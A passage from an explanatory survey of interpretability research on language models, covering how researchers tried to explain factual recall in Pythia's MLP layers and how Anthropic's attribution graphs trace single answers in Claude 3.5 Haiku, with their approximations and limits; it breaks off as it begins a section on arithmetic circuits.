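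The team had reduced a language model to five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, with a simple input and three possible answers. This lost some of the behaviour, since the full model is right about all of these athletes and the small network is wrong about 14% of them. But the small network came from a real language model and was still right about most athletes, so it was a good target for a full explanation.

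### One neuron as an AND gate

The five layers can't do the task by giving each name a score and adding the scores up. If s is the basketball score, then adding would imply

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan both played basketball, so both terms on the left are high. At least one of the made-up names on the right must then score as high as their average. To avoid this, the network needs something that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either alone. One neuron can do this by computing

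ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

which is 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise. Pythia uses GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that can do nearly the same.

The simplest hypothesis was that neurons in these layers act as AND gates and directly output everything the model has learned about the person. To save space, each neuron would handle many names, and each name would activate its own combination of neurons. The team called this single-step detokenization, since it turns tokens into the thing they name in one step. As Google DeepMind's third post describes, they tested three of its predictions:

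- The five layers should work side by side, without using one another's results. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers by averaging what passed along them, performance fell significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence, because the later layers might only depend on layer 2 making some fixed change, such as doubling the surname's vector.
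- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan and ablated the neurons one at a time. Neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only pair of facts with a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and an Olympic year, possibly because both answers are years.
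- The neurons that feed head 16.20 should compute the AND themselves.

To test the last of these, the team needed to measure how much a quantity behaves like an AND. They took its average value E in four situations and calculated

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

The excess is 1 for an AND gate (1 − 0 − 0 + 0), 0 for anything that just adds the names up, and −1 for an OR gate (1 − 1 − 1 + 0). In the typical neuron, only about 23% of the excess came from its own activation function. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have combined the names. The team made many subjective choices in designing this test and warned against relying on it too heavily, but they rejected the hypothesis based on this test and the other two results together.

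### Scrambling the names first

The next hypothesis, hash and lookup, was that the model works in two stages. In computing, a hash function scrambles its input so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs. If the early layers did this to names, "Michael Jordan" would get a code unlike those for "Michael Smith" or "Tim Jordan". A later neuron could then respond to the codes of all baseball players without also responding to one player's first name paired with another's surname. The scrambling would work for any name, and only the later layers would contain facts.

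The strict version of the hypothesis, that the early layers only scramble, is false. If it were true, the sport should be unreadable from those layers' output. The team trained a simple linear classifier on the activity after each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for famous names than for unknown ones, which a pure scrambler would not do.

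The team found some support for a looser version. They compared real names with mixtures of them, as in the equation for s, and found that the layers removed 60–70% of the additive structure. Randomly initialised layers remove much less. But the trained layers could be removing it for other reasons, or could also be doing much else.

They also found one neuron that looked like part of a lookup stage. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron works partly by amplifying evidence of baseball that earlier layers have already produced, but it still detected most baseball players after the team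 removed the obvious directions carrying that evidence.

On ordinary text, the neuron also responded to words that seemed unrelated to baseball, such as "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader suggested that the response to "goal" may make sense. The neuron lowers the score for American football as well as raising the score for baseball, and American football has no goalkeepers.

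The team tested whether the neuron looks up individual athletes or only amplifies. They tried to remove from each athlete's vector everything it shared with the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes, and found that the neuron still did somewhat better than chance. This looked like evidence of individual lookup until they realised that the procedure might not remove all the shared information if the vectors were noisy. They kept the looser hypothesis, but mainly because they could not think of a result that would clearly refute it.

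Google DeepMind's post concludes that the team "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of its goal. The team knew what went into the five layers, what came out, and that the layers depend on each other, but it didn't know how the neurons turn a particular pair of names into a sport. The data may also have been too limited, since the team studied only 1,500 facts, while the five layers contain about 50,000 neurons and probably help to recall more than 50,000 facts.

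### Why a list of facts has no shorter description

The team later argued that there may not have been much to find. To see why, suppose that three first names and three surnames, each numbered 0 to 2, combine to name nine athletes. The table compares each athlete's sport with the sum of their two numbers modulo 3.

| First name, surname | Sum modulo 3 | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | football |
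| 0, 1 | 1 | baseball |
| 0, 2 | 2 | football |
| 1, 0 | 1 | basketball |
| 1, 1 | 2 | baseball |
| 1, 2 | 0 | basketball |
| 2, 0 | 2 | baseball |
| 2, 1 | 0 | basketball |
| 2, 2 | 1 | football |

A reader can use the rule to work out a covered number in the middle column, but can only guess a covered sport. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill in the last column and only 1,023 descriptions shorter than ten bits, so at least 94% of the possible columns have no description that short. Listing the sports one by one takes a little over 14 bits.

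The gap widens as the tables grow. The modular addition model gives 12,769 answers, which would take about 87,000 bits to list, but one line of arithmetic generates them all. Listing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits if the three sports are equally common, and if no rule predicts an athlete's sport, no description can be much shorter than that.

A long description can still be easy to understand. A network with one neuron for each athlete would be easy to interpret, even though it would need many neurons. Nanda and colleagues concede this, but see no reason why training would produce such a simple arrangement when many that are hard to interpret also give the right answers.

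Google DeepMind's fourth post develops this into an argument about what the middle of a network can contain. It distinguishes microfeatures, which pick out one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). In pure memorisation, no macrofeature available beforehand helps with the answer, because otherwise the network could use it to generalise. Partway through the calculation, the network can therefore contain only three kinds of information about the task: the names themselves, a rough version of the answer, and arbitrary mixtures of individual athletes.

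One can always write down such a mixture. For a neuron whose activity is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it begins

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

and continues through every athlete. Each neuron is then a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of thousands of these tables that happens to be highest for the right sport. This description is exact, but no more informative than the original list of athletes and sports.

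The team also trained toy networks with one or two MLP layers to learn random yes-or-no labels for pairs of integers. They found no meaningful intermediate states in these networks either, although they had all the data and could generate more.

The argument still allows another kind of explanation. Hash and lookup, for example, would have been informative if true, even though the scrambled codes mean nothing in themselves. Another possibility is that each neuron contributes weak evidence about the answer and the network adds it up. Google DeepMind's post accepts that such structure could exist, but objects that there are endless hypotheses of this kind to test and that it is unclear what anyone could do with the right one.

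Few real tasks are pure memorisation, either. Most English plurals are formed by adding "s", so only exceptions like "children" need to be memorised. In the small table, if every athlete with surname 2 played football, one rule would replace three entries and leave six to memorise. Facts can also predict each other, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. The team therefore expects meaningful intermediate features in such tasks, but only for the part that follows rules.

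An athlete's name also gives some clues to their sport. Its last token alone predicts the sport better than chance, perhaps because some surnames belong to one famous athlete and some sports are more popular in particular cultures. But these clues are too weak to account for the model's accuracy. The team deliberately chose a task with as few such clues as possible, so its failure is weaker evidence about MLP layers that do something other than recall.

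### Explaining the inputs and outputs instead

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table. Researchers already treat the embedding this way and don't ask how the model calculates the row for "Jordan". The early layers would be a second table, which the team calls a multi-token embedding, with a row for each name or phrase the model has learned.

Pythia's first MLP layer fits this description exactly. The attention and MLP halves of each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP layer's input depends only on the current token. Researchers could replace all its neurons with a table that has one row per token without changing the model's output.

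For the five layers that recall sports, the explanation would cover the name tokens that go in, the directions in the resulting vector that represent the sport and other facts, and the later heads that read those directions, but not how the neurons produce the vector. This is much less than the full explanation the team set out to find, but it could still be enough to study how a model uses facts when it reasons. The team expects most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and late layers.

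This approach works best if the early layers respond only to the name. If they also depended on all the preceding text, the table would need a row for every possible text. For athletes, the rest of the prompt made little difference. The team's last post tested the idea on ordinary text by comparing the activity at a token with and without its distant context. In the early layers the two were similar but not the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 but often below 0.95 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The similarity was lower for punctuation and for words like "and" and "of".

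Not knowing how the layers produce facts also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether they have found all the facts stored there, and whether they have changed one. In a discussion under the first post, Nanda pointed out that a well-known method for editing facts added a "louder" fact that drowned out the original. From the model's behaviour alone, this looks the same as replacing the original.

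Nanda later reviewed the project and called its results "fairly negative". He defended the attempt and counted the account of the wider circuit, from name to answer, among the studies of factual recall he trusts most. But he said that the project took much longer than it should have, that few researchers had built on it, and that it moved him away from ambitious interpretability towards other methods, such as transcoders.

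### How the model reads the facts out

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied what happens after the lookup, mainly in the same Pythia model, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that several mechanisms together produce the answer, rather than any single component. Each mechanism raises the scores of many words, and the right answer scores highest because all of them raise its score.

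Some heads read mainly from the subject, here the Colosseum, and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy", whatever the question is. For example, one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads read mainly from the words "country of" and raise the scores of many country names, almost regardless of the subject. A third group does both. The MLP layers at the last token raise the scores of many possible answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

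Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could add 1 point if a number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 from every total. The number 6 then scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 score −0.5 and 5 scores −1.5. Neither test is enough by itself, but only multiples of 6 score above zero.

*Fact Finding* left out part of this by comparing only three sports in its readout. Anything that raises all three equally cancels out, much as in the GPT-2 study's comparison of two names. Chughtai and colleagues' study was also limited, because they used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted a prompt as successful if the right answer was among the model's top ten. They also assumed that the facts were already present at the subject, so their results don't show how the early layers look them up.

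The neat division into stages may not hold in newer models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can recall a given fact. These layers were often not next to each other, so a single block like Pythia's layers 2 to 6 would be the wrong part to treat as a black box.

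### Many neurons, but readable ones

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, made explaining models neuron by neuron look less hopeless. It revisited three common objections to the approach, including the objection that facts involve too many neurons.

Their main change was to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Because each neuron has one fixed output vector, its contribution can be simple even when the inputs that activate it are not. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

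Shone and Dunlap confirmed that researchers usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They concluded that facts are readable even though no single neuron contains them.

This undermines one reason for pessimism about neurons. Nanda and colleagues had expected a "dense and uninterpretable" arrangement and advised researchers to leave it alone. If most of the neurons involved in a fact have recognisable outputs, researchers can follow an answer as it builds up, which the lookup-table approach doesn't allow, and might also notice when the answer depends on something it shouldn't.

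But it does not overturn the earlier conclusion, because it answers a weaker question. *Fact Finding* asked how the weights recognise a particular pair of names, which a neuron's output can't show. Knowing that a neuron makes "John" more likely doesn't explain why it is active for a password cracker and a Gospel but not for millions of other phrases. The two cases share only the answer, as one would expect of entries in a lookup table.

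Neurons like these are also consistent with the argument from memorisation. That argument rules out useful intermediate concepts other than the names and rough versions of the answer, and a neuron that promotes a word related to the answer could be contributing to a rough version. The Google DeepMind team had itself found a neuron with a readable output, the one for baseball, and still couldn't explain the five layers.

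To overturn this conclusion, researchers would have to explain from the weights why "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" activate the neurons that make the model more likely to answer "basketball". They would also have to use the weights to predict correctly what happens for "Michael Duncan" before running the model.

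## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The *Fact Finding* team tried to explain how a network recalls 1,500 facts. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method with the narrower aim of tracing how a model arrived at one token of its answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

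For each prompt, the researchers produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on that prompt and how strongly each one affected the others and the answer. Working on one prompt at a time makes this feasible for a commercial model, because only a tiny fraction of the features are active on any one prompt and the researchers can treat as constant some parts of the model that would change on another prompt. However, the graph doesn't support direct claims about how the model handles other prompts.

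### A substitute for the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. They use it because an ordinary transcoder covers only one MLP layer. When a concept stays active through ten layers, ten ordinary transcoders may each have a feature for it, which fills the graph with near-copies.

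If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the activity of that layer's features is

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k · x_k)

and the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer L is

ŷ_L = D_(1→L) · a₁ + D_(2→L) · a₂ + … + D_(L→L) · a_L

The E tables hold the reading weights, and the D tables hold the writing weights. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training brings ŷ_L close to the real MLP output at every layer and penalizes active features so that few are active at once.

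The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token. Its normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs is 21.7%. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active at each token and an error of 11.5%.

Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku, where the transcoder's larger error could lower agreement.

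A substitute that disagrees this often is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep the residual stream at a steady size, at their values from the original model. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the error nodes are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. The match doesn't support the explanation, since the error nodes would guarantee it even if the features were useless.

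### From features to a graph

With the attention patterns and scaling factors frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

effect = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The weight between the two features is the sum of every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on a feature add up exactly to its input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4.0 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so its effect is 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. A "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error node adds −0.3. The "say Austin" feature therefore receives 2.9 in total, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold.

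Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of such connections. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the answer. They ignore the signs of the effects on each node and convert them into shares, which in the example are 57%, 34% and 9%. Then they multiply the shares along each path to the output and add the products. If "Texas" has a 57% share in "say Austin", and "say Austin" has a 60% share in the output "Austin", then "Texas" has an influence of 0.57 × 0.60 = 34% through this path, plus any influence through other paths.

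With the default settings, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the connections responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections. For one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence would have left 236.

The last step is manual. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then group features that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The prompt activates three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the three form one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings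 they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training.

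The graph shows both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin" features. The shortcut is a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

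Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups first, then checked this in the original model by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output the capital of another state. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

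Lindsey and colleagues then tried to change the intermediate step. They used a second prompt about the state containing Oakland, and its graph had the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt. The model then output "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also changed the answer, though features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

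This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on this prompt. If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, we wouldn't expect inserting California to produce California's capital. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the normal answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

A graph also doesn't explain how the model stores the facts it uses. Ameisen and colleagues traced the 18-layer model's answer to "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a prompt much like those in *Fact Finding*. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another runs from the name and promotes basketball. But at the token "Jordan" they found a complicated mixture of features. Some respond to "Michael", some to other celebrities, and one responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. A feature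 in layer 1 already responds to the full name. The researchers put all of these into one group. Because the graph uses features in place of neurons, it can't show how the neurons recognise the name, which is what the Google DeepMind team had wanted to know.

### What each approximation costs

Each step of the method simplifies the model, and the losses add up.

| Approximation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Features replace MLP neurons | Error nodes hold whatever the features miss, and nobody can interpret them |
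| Attention patterns stay fixed | The graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another |
| Only active features appear | The graph omits features that matter because something suppressed them |
| Pruning removes weak nodes and connections | About 20% of the influence on the answer disappears |
| Researchers group features by hand | The groups are subjective and hide differences between their members |
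| The final diagram shows selected groups | Nobody has measured how much of the answer these groups account for |

The graph doesn't show the inputs to error nodes, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. A more lenient measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. It was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the separate ones.

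Unusual text makes the problem worse. In a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, someone asked Haiku to write malicious software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Holding attention patterns fixed can hide the whole mechanism. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. The explanation depends on the earlier "Aunt", which matches the last word of the prompt. Researchers had already worked out how induction heads use such a match in much smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a step backwards, and that in many cases the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

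Suppressed features are hard to find because almost all of the 30 million features are inactive on any given prompt. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers had to notice that these default features were inactive, which they did by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

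Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published case studies from these successes and describe them as existence proofs, so the studies can't show how common a mechanism is. In one study, features for the word "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the line that ended with that word, and suppressing them changed the line. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always choose its rhymes in advance.

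### Does the substitute work like the original?

Even a substitute that reproduced every MLP output perfectly might calculate those outputs differently from the original model. Olah (2025) compares this to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in the same order, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used. Ameisen and colleagues need the substitute to calculate outputs in the same way as the original, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. They can't guarantee it, so they test for it afterwards, mainly by changing features in the original model, as in the Dallas example.

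These tests are weaker than they first appear. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, because the test uses the same fixed weights and attention patterns from which the researchers calculated the connection. It is stronger evidence if C and the word respond too. So the fall in "Texas" after the researchers suppressed "Dallas" may prove little, while the change of answer counts for more. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

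The researchers also have considerable freedom in how they run these tests. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect, so they push it to a negative multiple of its original value. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that strong pushes are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but a strong push can also show what a feature can do without showing how much it contributed on the original prompt.

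Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader tests on the 18-layer model that did not rely on a favourable example. In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. In the second, influence along whole paths predicted the effect on the output better than direct connections did.

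In the other test, they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but already differed considerably in detail (normalised squared error of about 0.4). The differences grew with each further layer. Errors in the size of the effects grew much faster than errors in their direction, and larger transcoders did worse. The graphs therefore seem reliable for effects a few layers away but much less reliable for long chains, which researchers often want to explain.

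Cross-layer transcoders are also biased toward shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a group of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses all the Copenhagen features into layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits part of the mechanism if the original model does reinforce these features across layers.

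*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the same problem in a hand-built network whose mechanism is therefore known. The network computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer does preliminary calculations for each pair, and its second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour using only first-layer features, which responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Training encourages this because every active feature adds to the penalty, while letting an active feature write to one more layer adds little.

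This bias produces graphs with too few steps. It could have created or exaggerated the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it doesn't explain why the graph also contains the longer route through "Texas". If a graph shows only a shortcut, the model still may not have memorised the answer. Olah discusses a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which would train the substitute to match both the original's output and the way it responds to small changes in its input.

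### Why a graph is not a circuit for a behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested their name circuit on sentences from 15 templates and could report its average performance, which isn't possible with a graph for one prompt. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath with researchers from five organisations, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". An execution trace records the lines a program ran on one input. It doesn't include the lines the program would have run on another input, or the rule for choosing between them. Similarly, the Dallas graph can show how Haiku reached "Austin", but not how it finds the state capital for any city.

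Researchers can graph more prompts to see whether a mechanism recurs, and the Oakland graph suggests that the Dallas mechanism does. But different graphs often contain different features, even when the model seems to be doing the same thing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found very similar mechanisms. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

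The difficulty is partly that features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. To merge graphs into a general circuit, someone would have to decide which features count as the same, a judgement researchers already make when they group features by hand for a single prompt.

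A view across all inputs should in principle be available directly from the transcoder's weights, which don't change from prompt to prompt. The direct weight from feature i to a later feature j is

V_ij = (sum of i's output vectors at the layers in between) · (j's input vector)

The problem is interference between features. Millions of them share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them. If two features are never active together, the weight between them has no effect on the model's behaviour, but it can still be large. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They also checked a sample of features on about 150 million tokens of text and found that, even among positive weights larger than 99.9999% of the rest, a significant proportion joined features that were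 never active together.

They tried to correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how active i tends to be when j is active:

corrected weight = V_ij × average(a_i · a_j) / average(a_j)

This made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but it also promoted some tiny weights simply because the two features often occur together. It also misses suppression, because if one feature always silences another, they are never active together and the corrected weight is zero. Neither version includes effects that pass through attention heads, which depend on where the heads attend on each prompt.

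The analysis worked better when restricted to a narrow set of inputs, most clearly for the addition of two numbers, where the researchers could examine every problem. For most language tasks, nobody can list every input. Ameisen and colleagues say they aim for a circuit whose units and connections mean the same thing on every input, and that their graphs fall short of this.

### Tests on other models

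*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to GPT-2 small's year-completion task, which researchers had also used to test ACDC. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Researchers working by hand had already found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%. It then used the graph for this one prompt to choose features and tested them on about a hundred starting years.

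The graph did lead to relevant features, several of which were active just before large numbers in ordinary text, including prices and percentages. But individual features often didn't compare years the way the neurons had. The most influential one promoted years above about 60 with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and promoted years from 10 to about 30.

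A graph for a single prompt can hide how narrow a feature's range is. A feature that works only for starting years near 11 is part of the explanation for 1711 but would be missing from a graph for 1760. Goodfire had to test other years to see this. The replication was partial, since the method found useful parts of the mechanism without guidance on where to look but didn't recover the earlier account. Goodfire couldn't explain why some features looked like comparisons in ordinary text but not in its measurements.

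Other researchers can now make their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library and a website for exploring the graphs on Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform. Two participants in Anthropic's Fellows program developed the library. The first examples used Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly two billion and one billion parameters. When Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote their review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site. The review reports that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, but that small models tended to show less interesting behaviour and error nodes often blocked the important paths.

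Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for this training. Many groups use per-layer transcoders instead. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to extend the graphs to a model that also processes images, though it still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in the model's own neurons, without a transcoder.

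Better transcoders have reduced error nodes' share of the influence on the answer but not eliminated it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total of 360 per token. Compared with using a fixed number in each layer, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902 on 100 prompts. Error nodes still accounted for more than a third of the influence on average.

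### Explaining where the model attends

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed the missing attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's attention score depends on a product of the residual streams at two tokens. If each stream is roughly a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

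score ≈ sum over all pairs of (activity of i) × (activity of j) × (how well i's query matches j's key)

Here i is a feature at the token that attends, and j is a feature at the token it attends to. The full formula also includes terms for errors and constants. With 200 active features at each token, one head has 40,000 feature pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and inspect the largest.

This filled in the "Aunt Sally" example. Some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical aunt names. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently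 because other heads compensate when only a few are changed, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

The researchers also returned to a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The original graph had only connected the letter B in the question to the answer "B". The new analysis found heads that attend to options with active "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers couldn't work out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues had stopped at a similar point in their analysis of Chinchilla.

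Information can pass between two distant transcoder features through too many chains of attention heads to separate. To find out which heads carry each connection, Kamath and colleagues therefore gave up part of the original design and used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. This makes the effects through MLP layers nonlinear, so they may be harder to interpret or more specific to the one prompt. The method also cannot automatically identify why a head ignored other tokens, even though tokens compete for its attention.

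By 2026, Neuronpedia also offered graphs that include attention, using work by the research group OpenMOSS. But Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". Their proposed method needs many contrasting inputs instead of one, and compares queries and keys across them to find the few shared directions that produce high attention scores.

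## Adding two numbers: many small rules at once

Addition is one of the few skills of a commercial language model that researchers can test exhaustively. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues recorded which features of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active on each. But no small set of components produces the answers. In models whose neurons researchers have examined, thousands of neurons each contribute slightly to the correct answer. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three groups explained how language models add, and their accounts look quite different.

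### A bag of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". The problems used the four basic operations and numbers up to 300. These models read each number as a single token, so they can't work through it digit by digit as people do on paper.

Activation patching showed that few attention heads matter. For addition in Llama3-8B, six heads and the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.97. Three of the six are also used for the other operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer.

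The score of 0.97 comes from dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then rescaling so that a fully ablated model scores 0. It is not the percentage of sums the circuit gets right. A circuit that gives the right number a logit of 19 and a wrong number a logit of 20 would score 0.95 before rescaling, although its answer is wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues then turned to the neurons. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. They sorted these into types:

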